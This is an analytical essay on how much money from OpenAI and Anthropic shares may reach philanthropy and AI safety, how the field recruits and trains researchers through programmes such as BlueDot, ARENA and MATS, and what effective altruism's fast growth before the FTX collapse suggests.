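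A tax deadline can be a reason to open a donor-advised fund, even for someone with no charity in mind, but no similar deadline applies to money leaving the fund. In January 2005, donors responding to the Indian Ocean tsunami also hurried to beat a tax deadline, but they were sending their money to relief agencies.

Advisers influence what happens next. Coefficient Giving runs pooled funds for people who want to give more than $250,000 a year, and Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation offer similar help. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, explained their appeal in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the record of a July 2026 discussion with Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving. In Reich's experience, rich people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage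 only two of the three. A pooled fund can let them do all three because somebody else employs the staff.

Commercial wealth advisers have different incentives. Reich said that these advisers were marketing donor-advised funds to Anthropic employees as a place to leave money until the employees had a strategy. The organisation that holds such a fund charges fees on the balance, so it earns more if the money stays in the fund.

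Many of these donors also believe that the next few years will decide how AI turns out. If they are right, a grant in 2027 could help prevent a disaster, while the same grant in 2040 might come too late. This belief is the main reason to expect them to give faster than earlier generations of rich people did.

### Ransohoff's estimate

In May 2026 Ransohoff, in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, estimated how much money OpenAI and Anthropic shares might bring to philanthropy. Nan Ransohoff, who is head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, counted three pools:

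- **The OpenAI Foundation** owns 26% of OpenAI. At a valuation of $850 billion, that stake was worth about $220 billion.
- **Anthropic's seven co-founders** had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Ransohoff assumed that they owned 13% of a company worth $900 billion. Multiplying $900 billion by 13% and then by 80% gives $94 billion, which she rounded to $90 billion.
- **Anthropic's employees** had $20–40 billion in donor-advised funds by an earlier estimate, made when the company was worth $350 billion. Scaling this up to $900 billion gives $51–103 billion. She chose $60 billion to be conservative.

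The three pools add up to $370 billion. Ransohoff assumed the donors would want to give away 10% a year, or $37 billion. Americans give about $600 billion a year to charity, so this would add about 6%. It would also be 20 times what the main AI safety funders expected to give in 2026.

She argued that 10% was cautious because, on average, foundations pay out 5–9% of their assets a year and donor-advised funds pay out 20–25%. In her most optimistic case, both companies double in value and donors give 15% a year, for a total of roughly $100 billion.

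The table shows how the yearly total changes with the payout rate and the size of the pools. The $280 billion column uses Olson's lower figure of $130 billion for the OpenAI Foundation's stake. That figure matches investors' $500 billion valuation of OpenAI in late 2025. In the last column, all three pools have doubled.

| Payout rate | Pools of $280 billion | Pools of $370 billion | Pools of $740 billion |
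|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | $3.4 billion | $4.4 billion | $8.9 billion |
| 5% | $14 billion | $18.5 billion | $37 billion |
| 10% | $28 billion | $37 billion | $74 billion |
| 20% | $56 billion | $74 billion | $148 billion |

The payout rate affects giving more than the size of the pools does. Raising the rate from 1.2% to 10% increases giving about eightfold, while going from the smallest pools to the largest increases it less than threefold. A crash in AI shares could have an even larger effect, and it would shrink all three pools at once.

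### How fast do rich people give?

The 1.2% in the table comes from the range Reich gave in the Asterisk discussion. He said even the wealthy have tended to give away only 1–1.5% a year, including during earlier public campaigns that urged them to give more. He blamed the structures that hold the money more than the individual donors. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which many treat as enough, and sets no minimum payout for donor-advised funds.

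Berger thought 10% was plausible because these donors may spend faster than others have. But he said the range of outcomes was much wider than a single figure of about $40 billion a year suggests, because the payout rate and share prices are both very uncertain. He was less worried about donor-advised funds, which he believed pay out around 20% a year on average.

Reich replied that this average could hide a lot of idle money, since the industry does not publish figures for each fund. If ten people each have $1 million in an account, two give everything away and eight give nothing, the average payout is 20%. Reich expects many young Anthropic employees to give nothing, at least for a while, because they have demanding jobs and will want to learn about philanthropy first.

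Reich and Ransohoff disagree partly because their percentages apply to different pools of money. Reich's 1–1.5% appears to be the share of their total wealth that rich people give. Ransohoff's 10% applies only to money that donors have already set aside for charity, most of which is no longer personal wealth. The OpenAI Foundation's shares belong to a charity, and employees can't take back shares they have put in a donor-advised fund. Reich's rate fits the founders best, since they still own most of what they have promised.

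Giving each pool its own rate therefore makes more sense. The OpenAI Foundation would give $11 billion a year at 5%. Employees would give $12 billion at 20%, the average for donor-advised funds. The founders would give about $1 billion of their $90 billion at 1.2%. The total is $24 billion, or 6.5% of the $370 billion.

Even the $24 billion total may be too high for the next few years. The OpenAI Foundation has promised to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, less than half a percent of Ransohoff's figure for its stake. Berger said the foundation is technically still a public charity, so the 5% rule does not yet apply to it, though he suspects it eventually will. If the foundation stayed at $1 billion a year, the total would drop to $14 billion.

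In one encouraging precedent, Coefficient Giving directed about $1 billion in 2025, and Transformer's figures imply that Moskovitz was worth roughly $10 billion. A determined donor can therefore give away close to 10% of their wealth a year. Ten percent somewhat overstates Moskovitz's rate, because some of the money came from other donors and charitable entities already held some of his and Tuna's wealth. They also took 14 years after founding Good Ventures to reach this level of giving.

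Others expect urgency to speed up giving this time. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that AI wealth comes with a sense of both extreme peril and great promise, which should push donors to act. But he also said that few technology executives have given away all they meant to. Adam Nash expects younger donors to give sooner, but he runs Daffy, which sells donor-advised funds to them.

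Believing that AI will soon transform the world can also be a reason to delay giving. Someone who expects Anthropic to be worth several times more in three years may keep their shares so they can give more later. Transformer reported that buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell, because many employees thought the company was undervalued. Employees who won't sell their own shares may also be slow to let their donor-advised funds sell.

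### What changed when Anthropic listed

The value of the Anthropic founders' pledge grew more than fivefold between January and November 2026, although the founders did not increase the proportion they had pledged. In January, Fortune (2026) reported a Forbes estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder, based on an earlier and much lower valuation, which makes the pledge worth about $21 billion. It was worth $38 billion by March and, in Ransohoff's estimate, $90 billion by May. Anthropic went public on 19 November at $83 a share, which made the pledge worth $112 billion.

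The pledge's value can shrink just as easily. The shares first traded publicly at $111.50 and closed at $81.91 five days later, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). The pledge was worth about $150 billion at the first price and $110 billion at the second. The $40 billion difference is more than 20 times what AI safety's main funders expect to give in 2026.

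The founders have converted to cash only about 1.4% of their $140 billion in holdings (of which $112 billion is 80%). Each sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering, for $280 million. The seven sales total just under $2 billion, which matches the amount that Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, says went to existing shareholders. Nobody can force the founders to give away that cash or their remaining shares. Callahan nevertheless expects Anthropic's donors to keep their promises eventually, if only because they will have more money than they could use or would want to leave to their children.

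Most employees have to wait. A lock-up is an agreement not to sell shares for a set time after a listing, and Anthropic's ends in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the schedule:

- On the first day of trading, current and former staff and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares, worth $26 billion at the offer price.
- On 15 December and 5 January, 303 million more shares become free each time, and on 19 January and 2 February, 353 million. These include shares that belong to outside investors.
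- Shortly after Anthropic reports its results for 2026, another 1.7 billion become free. The rest follow in stages over the next year.

Pollard reports that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so charities cannot expect the bulk of employees' money before then. Some of these employees could have given in November, and some had cash from the February tender offer.

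Anthropic has also promised money of its own, which Ransohoff's estimate did not include. In October it announced a Public Benefit Fund that would receive 5% of its shares, if stockholders approve. At the offer price, 5% of the shares outstanding would be worth about $56 billion. Anthropic will own the fund outright and has ruled out using it for lobbying or political donations. It has not decided which causes the fund will support or who will choose them, according to ABC News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026). It gave the example of helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

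Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, counting the new fund. This allows a rough check on Ransohoff's figure of $60 billion for employees. The founders' pledge covers about 10% of the shares outstanding, and the fund covers another 5%. If employees' gifts and the company's match make up the rest, they come to about 5%, or $56 billion at the offer price, which is close to her figure.

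Working charities have received far less than any of these sums. Shares still held in a donor-advised fund have not yet reached them. Moskovitz and Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025, but such a transfer funds no work until the nonprofit makes grants. In the days after the listing, the US Treasury Secretary said that at least one Anthropic co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children.

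Forecasters were also unsure how much would follow. In spring 2026, users of the play-money prediction site Manifold bet on *How much Anthropic money will have been donated to charity?*, which asked for the total by the end of 2030. They put a 32% chance on less than $1 billion, including 6% on nothing, and a 13% chance on more than $30 billion. Their median forecast was a little over $3 billion. Ransohoff's assumptions imply $15 billion a year from Anthropic's founders and employees, or $60 billion from 2027 to 2030. The market was small and predates the listing, so its low median is weak evidence, but the wide spread seems right.

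### How much will reach AI safety?

Most of this money will probably go to causes other than AI safety. Manifund's estimate of $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation in 2026 is a quarter of the $1 billion the foundation promised to give, and some of it is for work that isn't strictly AI safety. Anthropic says it will continue its AI safety research inside the company and that the Public Benefit Fund is for other kinds of giving. Daniela Amodei has said she expects the company's success to bring more support for disease research and for sharing AI's benefits around the world. Employees with ties to effective altruism may favour AI safety more, though many of them also care about malaria or farm animals.

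The next table applies three possible shares to Ransohoff's $370 billion. The highest, 25%, is roughly the OpenAI Foundation's share in 2026.

| Total given each year | 5% to AI safety | 10% to AI safety | 25% to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.4 billion (1.2% payout) | $0.2 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.1 billion |
| $18.5 billion (5% payout) | $0.9 billion | $1.9 billion | $4.6 billion |
| $37 billion (10% payout) | $1.9 billion | $3.7 billion | $9.3 billion |

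A share of about 10% seems reasonable, and would bring AI safety about $2.4 billion a year on the $24 billion total with separate rates. That would more than double the roughly $1.85 billion that the main funders expected to give in 2026. This is unlikely before 2028, because the lock-ups last well into 2027 and new donors tend to start slowly. The true figure could easily be a few hundred million dollars or several billion. Berger, who talks to many of these donors, told Smith that Coefficient Giving had "basically no idea" what the future would bring, since Anthropic's donors will each decide individually.

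Some of the surge has begun before the new donors can give much. In late 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argued that if a lot of Anthropic money was about to reach the charities he supported, his own donations would do more good before it arrived. Coefficient Giving has reasoned similarly on a much larger scale. In July 2026 Berger said Coefficient Giving might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response to the expected wealth. That month it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, citing the prospect of much more future funding for such work.

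AI safety grants therefore probably jumped in 2026 partly because Moskovitz and Tuna spent their Facebook money sooner, expecting Anthropic money to follow. If the Anthropic money doesn't arrive, they will have less left to make up the difference.

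## How are people recruited, and where do they get stuck?

Many AI safety researchers go through several training programmes before getting a permanent job offer. In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation, which both run such programmes, described the usual route: an introductory course from BlueDot Impact, a skills course at ARENA, a research project through SPAR, a fellowship at MATS, and then a junior research post. People can skip steps, and some live on short grants between them. Starting is easy, but people get stuck near the end because more than two thousand people a year now finish a research fellowship and the field has few experienced staff to supervise them.

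### From first contact to a job

If effective altruists are typical, recruits mostly hear of the field from a friend, a podcast or 80,000 Hours. University groups also recruit people. Kairos runs a programme for the students who run these groups, and it grew from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100.

A newcomer can then take a free 90-minute course from BlueDot Impact, followed by one of its longer courses, which are also free and take 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, it trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and has now trained more than 10,000 in total. BlueDot has raised $71 million and awarded $12.6 million in grants. If it had spent all the rest on training, the cost would have been about $5,800 per person, so the real cost is probably much lower.

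ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches machine-learning engineering in London for five weeks. It had 26 in-person participants in May and June 2026, compared with 29 in the previous round, ARENA 7.0, and 27 in ARENA 6.0. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of about $1 million. Assuming ARENA had no other income, each participant cost about $12,000 if the grant paid for all three rounds, or about $18,000 if it paid for two.

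MATS's 12-week mentored fellowship received 2,203 applications for summer 2026. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that a language model screened out clearly unsuitable applicants, leaving 1,991, and then scored the rest on their research, technical and soft skills, leaving 804. Those 804 applied to particular mentors, who ranked 189 of them. MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7% of all applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list. Its call for applications offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing, so a fellow costs at least $27,000 before housing, meals, travel and staff. Pivotal, a similar fellowship, accepts about 3% of applicants and says comparable programmes accept 1–5%.

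AI companies run fellowships too. *Programs Directory*, compiled by a former Anthropic fellow, describes the company's programme as offering about four months of safety research with Anthropic mentors, a weekly stipend and plenty of computing power. Recent groups began in May and July 2026. Anthropic does not appear to publish how many people apply or where fellows work afterwards.

Short grants can fill the gaps. BlueDot Impact gives up to $20,000 for a small project, and $20,000 to $200,000 to someone who leaves a job to move into the field. According to its *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, applicants for the smaller grants need work already in progress and a specific cost that holds it back.

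The table compares five programmes, including SPAR, which Kairos runs, and LASR Labs, a research programme in London. The costs for BlueDot and ARENA are the rough estimates above. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Programme | Size | Acceptance rate | Cost per participant | Later careers, by the programme's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | over 10,000 people so far | – | below $5,800 | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months |
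| ARENA | 26 in the latest round | – | $12,000–18,000 | – |
| SPAR | over 500 expected in one round | – | – | Kairos traced about 80 people to full-time roles |
| MATS | 126 offers for summer 2026 | 5.7% | over $27,000 | about 80% in AI safety or security |
| LASR Labs | 12–16 in a round | – | – | 90% in AI safety or security |

### Why the outcome figures are too flattering

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, checked what 17 AI safety talent programmes publish about their results (*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, 2026). None had compared its participants with similar people who did not take part, and none had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began. Only two gave the response rate of the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome.

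"Working in AI safety" can mean many things. If 25% of BlueDot's 10,000 trainees were in "impactful roles", that would be 2,500 people, but BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* put the entire full-time AI safety workforce at about 2,000. Either many of those roles are outside AI safety, or the 25% applies to only some of the trainees. BlueDot also teaches biosecurity, which could explain part of the gap. LASR Labs' examples of alumni in AI safety or security include people at OpenAI and Coefficient Giving, whom a stricter count of safety researchers might leave out.

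Follow-up of alumni is also incomplete. MATS received 123 replies to its 2025 alumni survey and treats the results as an upper bound, because successful people are more likely to answer. A table of the results by cohort shows 83–100% of respondents working at AI safety organisations, but the written summary gives the figure as 50–80% or more. Thomas-Walters cites a response rate of 46% for an alumni survey that MATS published. At that rate, if 80% of respondents worked in the field, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 37% to 91%.

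The same person can appear in several programmes' results. Someone who takes a BlueDot course, attends ARENA, does a SPAR project and completes MATS before joining Redwood Research counts as a success for all four. Later programmes also have an advantage when results are compared, because their participants have already passed several rounds of selection.

Selection is the most serious problem, because MATS accepts about one applicant in 18, and people that able and keen might well have found a safety job without it. Thomas-Walters points out that 30% of its alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. A high placement rate could mean that MATS chooses people well, trains them well, or both.

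Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers faster, and that it can succeed even if some of them would have got there anyway. In an earlier MATS alumni survey, 10% said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail, though it never published the results. Speed is a reasonable aim in a field that expects dangerous AI soon, but participants' own guesses are weak evidence of how much time the programme saved them.

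### A fairer comparison

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants whom a programme narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. The evaluator would take scores from past rounds and check whether each person near the cut-off worked full-time on AI safety 18 months later. LinkedIn and published papers would show most of this, so the evaluator wouldn't need a survey. With enough applicants, the evaluator could also look for a jump in outcomes exactly at the cut-off, a method economists call regression discontinuity.

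The method works if people just above and just below the line are much alike, and they probably are. MATS (2026) found that information in the applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did.

Suppose 80% of the 126 people who got MATS offers end up working in AI safety, but so do 60% of the applicants who narrowly missed an offer. About 101 of the 126 would then work in the field, about 25 of them because of MATS. At $27,000 a fellow, each additional researcher would have cost at least $135,000.

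Even 25 might be too many. Thomas-Walters also asks whether the employer would otherwise have hired somebody equally good. If so, the programme changed who got the job but didn't add anyone to the field. If that were true of half the 25 jobs, the gain would fall to about 13 people. Only employers know who they would have hired instead, and none of the 17 programmes has published anything on this.

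A study needs about 80 people in each group to reliably distinguish a rate of 80% from one of 60%. MATS could gather that many near misses from two rounds with waiting lists as long as the latest one, although some people on a list may later get a place or attend another fellowship. Smaller programmes would have to pool their data. The organisers would also need past applicants' consent, or another legal basis for using their data.

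This comparison would measure a programme's effect on people near the cut-off, which is what a funder needs to know when deciding whether to pay for 20 more places. It would not measure the effect on the best participants, who were never near the cut-off. That is a weakness if two or three people in each cohort produce most of the value, though those people are also the most likely to have succeeded anyway.

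A lottery among good applicants would give stronger evidence. Kidd objected that time is short and that slightly worse fellows could do harm, especially if placed with the best mentors. His objection doesn't apply to a study of past applicants, because it wouldn't affect who gets a place.

### Which people are in short supply?

Kairos and Constellation expected research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. Even 40% growth in a year would add only 440 posts to the roughly 1,100 that McAleese counted in 2025, or about one for every five fellows. A fellow's real odds of finding a post are somewhat better, because that count is incomplete, some fellows return to a degree, and others attend two programmes. Even so, junior researchers who can do useful work under supervision do not seem scarce.

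A shortage of people who can supervise new staff limits recruitment. For MATS, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They said organisations often had money for more staff but too few senior researchers to guide them, and that each senior researcher could mentor only a few juniors before quality fell. MATS itself needs about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. Some of the larger organisations had room for more people but could not get permission to open posts.

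Kairos and Constellation think the most severe shortage is of generalists, who manage projects, run programmes and lead organisations. They counted about 20 research fellowships but only about seven for other kinds of work, with around 300 places. Employers told them that a research vacancy attracts dozens of qualified applicants. Vacancies for other roles may attract hundreds of applicants, but often only 0 to 5 of them have the commitment, knowledge of AI safety and general competence that the job requires.

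BlueDot stresses the need for founders because it wants the field's workforce to grow from 2,000 to 100,000 by 2030. The workforce would have to more than double every year, and existing organisations could hardly absorb so many people. Muehlhauser, who works in grantmaking, thinks the field badly needs grantmakers. In *Survey of AI safety* (2026), one of the field's leaders wanted recruiters to concentrate on experienced people who could start organisations and bring others with them.

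Each group tends to see the shortage closest to its own work. Kairos and Constellation made their case for generalists in the post that launched a residency to train them, and BlueDot was testing a scheme to help founders. They may still be right, but this is a reason to be careful about anyone's ranking of the shortages. Coefficient Giving's careers programme, which also covers other causes, is less certain. Its plans for 2026 list as an open question whether talent, founders or something else would hold the field back if funding tripled for the long term.

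The different complaints are probably about the same shortage. Mentors, managers, founders and grantmakers all need good judgement about AI safety and enough experience to work without much guidance, so the field draws on the same small group for all four roles. A senior researcher who becomes a grantmaker has less time to mentor. Rapid growth makes the shortage worse for a while. When a field doubles every two to four years, at least half its staff joined within that time.

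*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes a research nonprofit's plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year and take on over 20 fellows annually. This would create jobs, but existing senior staff would also have to train and supervise the newcomers.

AI may further reduce demand for junior staff. The employers Teichman interviewed said that experienced engineers notice when an AI agent has designed a program badly, while beginners often accept its work. These employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer people for routine technical work and more people who can choose a research question.

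### Empty posts and rejected applicants

*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with seven leaders and talent specialists in the field and 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter it. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, in areas such as technology, policy and law. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single special-projects post, while other posts stayed empty for months.

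Both complaints can be accurate because they are often about different people. A nonprofit looking for someone to direct a research programme gains little from 300 graduates who need supervision. Counting applications also overstates the number of people available. If 600 people each apply for 20 jobs, employers receive 12,000 applications.

Sometimes, though, employers fail to recognise a suitable applicant. One manager regularly saw at least 20 applicants who looked ready to move to the next stage. At another organisation, people with impressive operations careers did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a candidate with a less obvious background excelled. After a few such experiences, a manager may trust only people whom a colleague has worked with. Teichman found that a recommendation from a known AI safety researcher counted for more than qualifications, interviews or even publications,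 but a lawyer with 20 years' experience outside the field has nobody who can provide one.

Hiring mistakes do a lot of harm to a small organisation, since its few managers must deal with the consequences. That explains some of the caution, but caution also does harm. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Many others learned little or nothing about why they had failed. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* collects rejection letters and offers draft templates that direct people to other opportunities. Kinder letters would be an easy improvement, though they would not increase the number of supervisors.

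### Pay, prestige and visas

Pay at nonprofits is decent but rarely the main attraction. Kairos advertised a generalist post at $90,000 to $150,000, with a $5,000 reward for anyone who referred the successful candidate. The leading AI companies can pay far more and offer shares as well. Someone with children and a mortgage may be less willing than a young researcher to accept a lower salary for a few years, so the pay gap makes the shortage of senior staff worse.

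Selective fellowships also offer prestige. In MATS's 2025 survey, 32 alumni said it had improved their skills, 30 that it had strengthened their CV, and 24 that it had given them professional connections. This prestige is somewhat useful to employers, who can save time by letting MATS sift through thousands of applicants. But Kairos and Constellation argue that many people who would make good organisers choose research fellowships because employers recognise them, and then stay in research even if it suits them less.

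Visas and travel exclude some people. MATS fellows work in Berkeley, London or remotely, depending on their mentor. Some employers require several days of in-person tests, which are hard for applicants who live far away or need a visa. TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time course for people who can't leave a job or family for months. Candidates who want to move abroad generally need an employer to sponsor them. Like pay, this tends to favour companies, because a large company with immigration lawyers can sponsor someone more easily than a nonprofit with ten staff can.

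### Do the programmes train staff for AI companies?

The respondent who wanted more experienced recruits also wrote that most fellowships act as internship programmes for the leading AI companies. They thought this was fine but that the field should do more. A harsher critic could say that donors are paying to train staff for some of the world's richest companies, which could pay for the training themselves. Safety researchers also make AI products more reliable, and so easier to sell, and may improve their employers' reputations.

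Some trainees clearly take this route. In MATS's *Summer 2026*, the page for one group of mentors lists Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI as places where fellows often end up. However, MATS's survey table can't show how many fellows left for leading AI companies. It puts 50–100% of respondents in each cohort at these companies and 83–100% at AI safety organisations, so the two categories must overlap too much to separate the two groups.

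Defenders reply that somebody has to make the companies' own models safe. Teichman's interviewees said that a change which reduces harmful answers must not make a model worse at coding or following instructions, and that outsiders can't study this work. Rohin Shah, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, made a similar point to Rob Wiblin in December 2025. He thinks implementing safety work within a company's competing constraints is harder than working out what to do. Shah has an obvious interest in the question, but he also knows these constraints first-hand.

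The reply is convincing about the need for safety staff in AI companies, but less so about fellowships as the way to supply them. Teichman also found that companies fill most implementation jobs with their own engineers, who already know the systems. Former fellows have a better chance at research jobs, and could do some of that research at a nonprofit or university.

The value of a fellow who joins a company also depends on whom it would have hired instead. The fellow could make a large difference if the alternative was an equally skilled person who would set safety aside whenever it delayed a product, but makes little difference if ten similar people with the same concerns were waiting for the job.

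A company that funds its own fellowship saves donors money, but it also chooses the topics. Anthropic's fellows, for example, work on topics that match the company's priorities. Nonprofits lack experienced supervisors, and some people who join companies may later return to fill that role, but nobody seems to have counted how many do.

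## What happened when effective altruism grew quickly?

AI safety now has more money than experienced people who can use it well. Effective altruism was in a similar position in 2021. The wealth its donors meant to give away had grown more than fourfold since 2015, while its membership had grown about threefold. More than a third of that wealth belonged to the founders of the crypto exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022.

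### Early publicity

The Centre for Effective Altruism rented its first office in 2013. About a dozen people worked there, in a badly lit basement room of an Oxford estate agency, and salaries started at £15,000 a year. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder, recalled in *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* (2022) that the Centre could pay staff at first only because he had lent it his life savings of £7,000.

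Effective altruism first attracted press attention for its ideas about giving and careers. Giving What We Can, started in 2009, asks people to pledge 10% of their income to effective charities. Its founder, Toby Ord, once estimated that each pledge was worth about $70,000 in future donations. 80,000 Hours promoted "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. The idea attracted press coverage, including an article headlined "Join Wall Street. Save the world." According to *Why hasn't effective altruism grown since 2015?*, search interest in the movement rose quickly from 2013, peaked in 2017 and then fell back to about its 2015 level.

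### The case for spreading ideas slowly

The headlines worried some of the movement's organisers. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, an essay on the Centre's strategy, compares publicity to the party game in which children whisper a message down a line until it comes out garbled. Fidelity is how accurately a message is passed on. It depends on how many ideas a channel can carry, how deeply it can explain them, whether listeners can respond, and whether the setting makes them willing to change their minds. A political argument on Twitter does badly on all four, while a long conversation or a conference lasting several days does well.

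Earning to give was the essay's main example. The full argument depends on whether somebody else would do the same job equally well, what a person is unusually good at, and which skills they would gain. MacAskill took 15 pages to explain it in a philosophy journal, and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote a 100-page thesis on it. Newspapers had space only for a slogan, and people then told organisers that effective altruism meant earning as much as possible and giving it to GiveWell's charities.

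A garbled message could do lasting harm in two ways. People who disliked the slogan might ignore the full argument later, so publicity could bring in recruits now but reduce the number who ever join. People who liked the slogan might join and gradually shift the movement towards the slogan's version of its ideas. The essay expressed uncertainty about how serious this second problem was, but the Centre became sceptical of mass media and came to prefer slower methods such as conferences.

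The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it was a handful of headlines. Nobody had measured how many readers the coverage attracted or put off. The argument is also weaker for simple ideas. Someone who remembers only that some charities achieve far more than others has understood most of what Giving What We Can wants them to know. The essay's author later accepted that effective giving was a fairly low-risk idea to spread.

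Around 2017, the movement's organisations shifted their focus from reaching new people to helping those already interested move into high-impact jobs. Media mentions and website traffic levelled off, but membership kept growing. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Todd estimated that the movement grew 10–20% a year between 2018 and 2020. He thought it might have grown faster with more outreach, and warned that organisations would eventually run out of moderately interested people to involve more deeply.

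### Money outgrows people

Todd estimated that, as of July 2021, donors intended to give $46 billion to effective altruism, most of it held in shares and cryptocurrency. Moskovitz and Tuna accounted for $22.5 billion and the FTX founders for $16.5 billion. Todd also counted about 7,400 active members, people who would rate their own involvement at 3 or more out of 5.

| | 2015 | 2020 or 2021 | Growth |
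|---|---|---|---|
| Committed funds | $10 billion | $46 billion | 4.6 times |
| Committed funds without FTX | $10 billion | $30 billion | 3.0 times |
| Money given in a year | $160 million | $420 million | 2.6 times |
| Active members | 2,500 | 7,400 | 3.0 times |

All these figures are rough, and Todd called the 2,500 "semi-made-up", but the table suggests that without FTX, committed money would have grown about as fast as membership. Actual giving grew slightly more slowly than membership. The extra money in 2021 was therefore mostly the paper value of one young company, which Todd warned could easily fall by 80% in a crash.

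He used a simple calculation to show why the movement's money might still grow by more than the cost of employing its people. Suppose the movement's donors employ 30% of its members at $100,000 each, and can spend 2% of their wealth every year without running it down. In 2015, salaries would have cost $75 million out of an available $200 million, leaving $125 million. With his rounded 2021 figures of 7,500 people and $50 billion, salaries would cost $225 million out of $1 billion, leaving $775 million. Without FTX, the surplus would still have roughly tripled, because when two amounts grow at the same rate, the gap between them grows too.

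Giving began to catch up with wealth in 2021. GiveWell raised about $540 million that year, up from $236 million in 2020, according to *Outreach Update for Board* (Arjmand and Hassenfeld, 2022). Very large donors accounted for most of the increase.

In February 2022, FTX's charitable foundation launched the Future Fund, which aimed to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. The fund supported work to improve humanity's long-term prospects (longtermist work), such as AI safety and pandemic prevention. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reported that the fund had made 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million, in its first four months.

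| How the fund found projects | Grants and investments | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | 25 | $73 million |
| Regrantors, outsiders with budgets to recommend grants | 168 | $31 million |
| An open call for applications | 69 | $26 million |

The fund gave more than 100 regrantors budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and usually approved the grants they recommended within 72 hours. One regrantor read a law student's paper on biological weapons and recommended a grant for the student. The fund approved it within a day, so the student could turn down a law firm's offer and work on biosecurity.

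The open call attracted over 1,700 applications but fewer new founders than the fund had hoped. About a quarter of the money, $34 million, went to making the effective altruism movement larger or stronger, more than went to biosecurity ($30 million) or AI ($20 million).

### The argument about free spending

By spring 2022 some members were uncomfortable with how the movement was spending its money. *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (Rosenfeld, 2022) described student groups that paid for weekly restaurant dinners and all-expenses-paid weekend retreats. Organisations flew students across the Atlantic for conferences, and there was a visitor programme in the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters. A few years earlier, Rosenfeld's friends in the movement had felt guilty about eating in expensive restaurants.

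Rosenfeld thought most of this spending was probably worthwhile, but he worried that outsiders and some committed members found it wasteful and self-serving. He also worried that money could distort judgement. A first-year student who started a longtermist group could get paid work, free travel and ample resources for the group, which made it harder to decide that longtermism was wrong. Rosenfeld had spoken to organisers who were unconvinced by longtermism but pursued it anyway for the money.

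Other critics feared that opportunists would join. A warning from that period, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, mentioned online groups for gaming grant applications and a $50,000 scholarship with no conditions from the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for high school students. The Future Fund had given that fellowship $5 million. One commenter on *The biggest risk of free-spending EA is not optics or epistemics* argued that opportunists do disproportionate damage because they benefit when nobody can tell who is doing real work, and that a movement in which they made up half the members might achieve almost nothing.

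Several replies to Rosenfeld defended the spending. One member had found the movement's earlier thrift off-putting, because people who believed their own cost-benefit calculations would have paid for the retreats. Another said job candidates more often asked why such important work paid so little than why it paid so much. Todd agreed that frugality had been a hard-to-fake sign of altruism, but thought it also excluded people with families or little money. He wanted to replace it with other signs of commitment, such as donating 10% of one's income.

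The fullest defence came from MacAskill, who worked with the Future Fund and co-wrote its June update. He argued that cheap lunches made sense when money was scarce, but that saving staff time was now worth more. He worried most that the movement would be too timid, since people criticise bad projects but rarely notice good ones that nobody started. He also calculated that if a student's place on a retreat costs $200, the expected donations exceed the cost as long as the student has more than a 1 in 500,000 chance of later donating $100 million.

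The sum is correct, but it leaves out the damage that large donors can do to a movement, which members would soon see. MacAskill's estimate of past returns has a similar problem. He estimated that about $200 million of spending had generated more than $30 billion for the movement, or 150 times the cost. FTX's two richest founders were worth about $30 billion on the figures he quoted, though he thought the return would still be well above 10 times the cost without a success like FTX.

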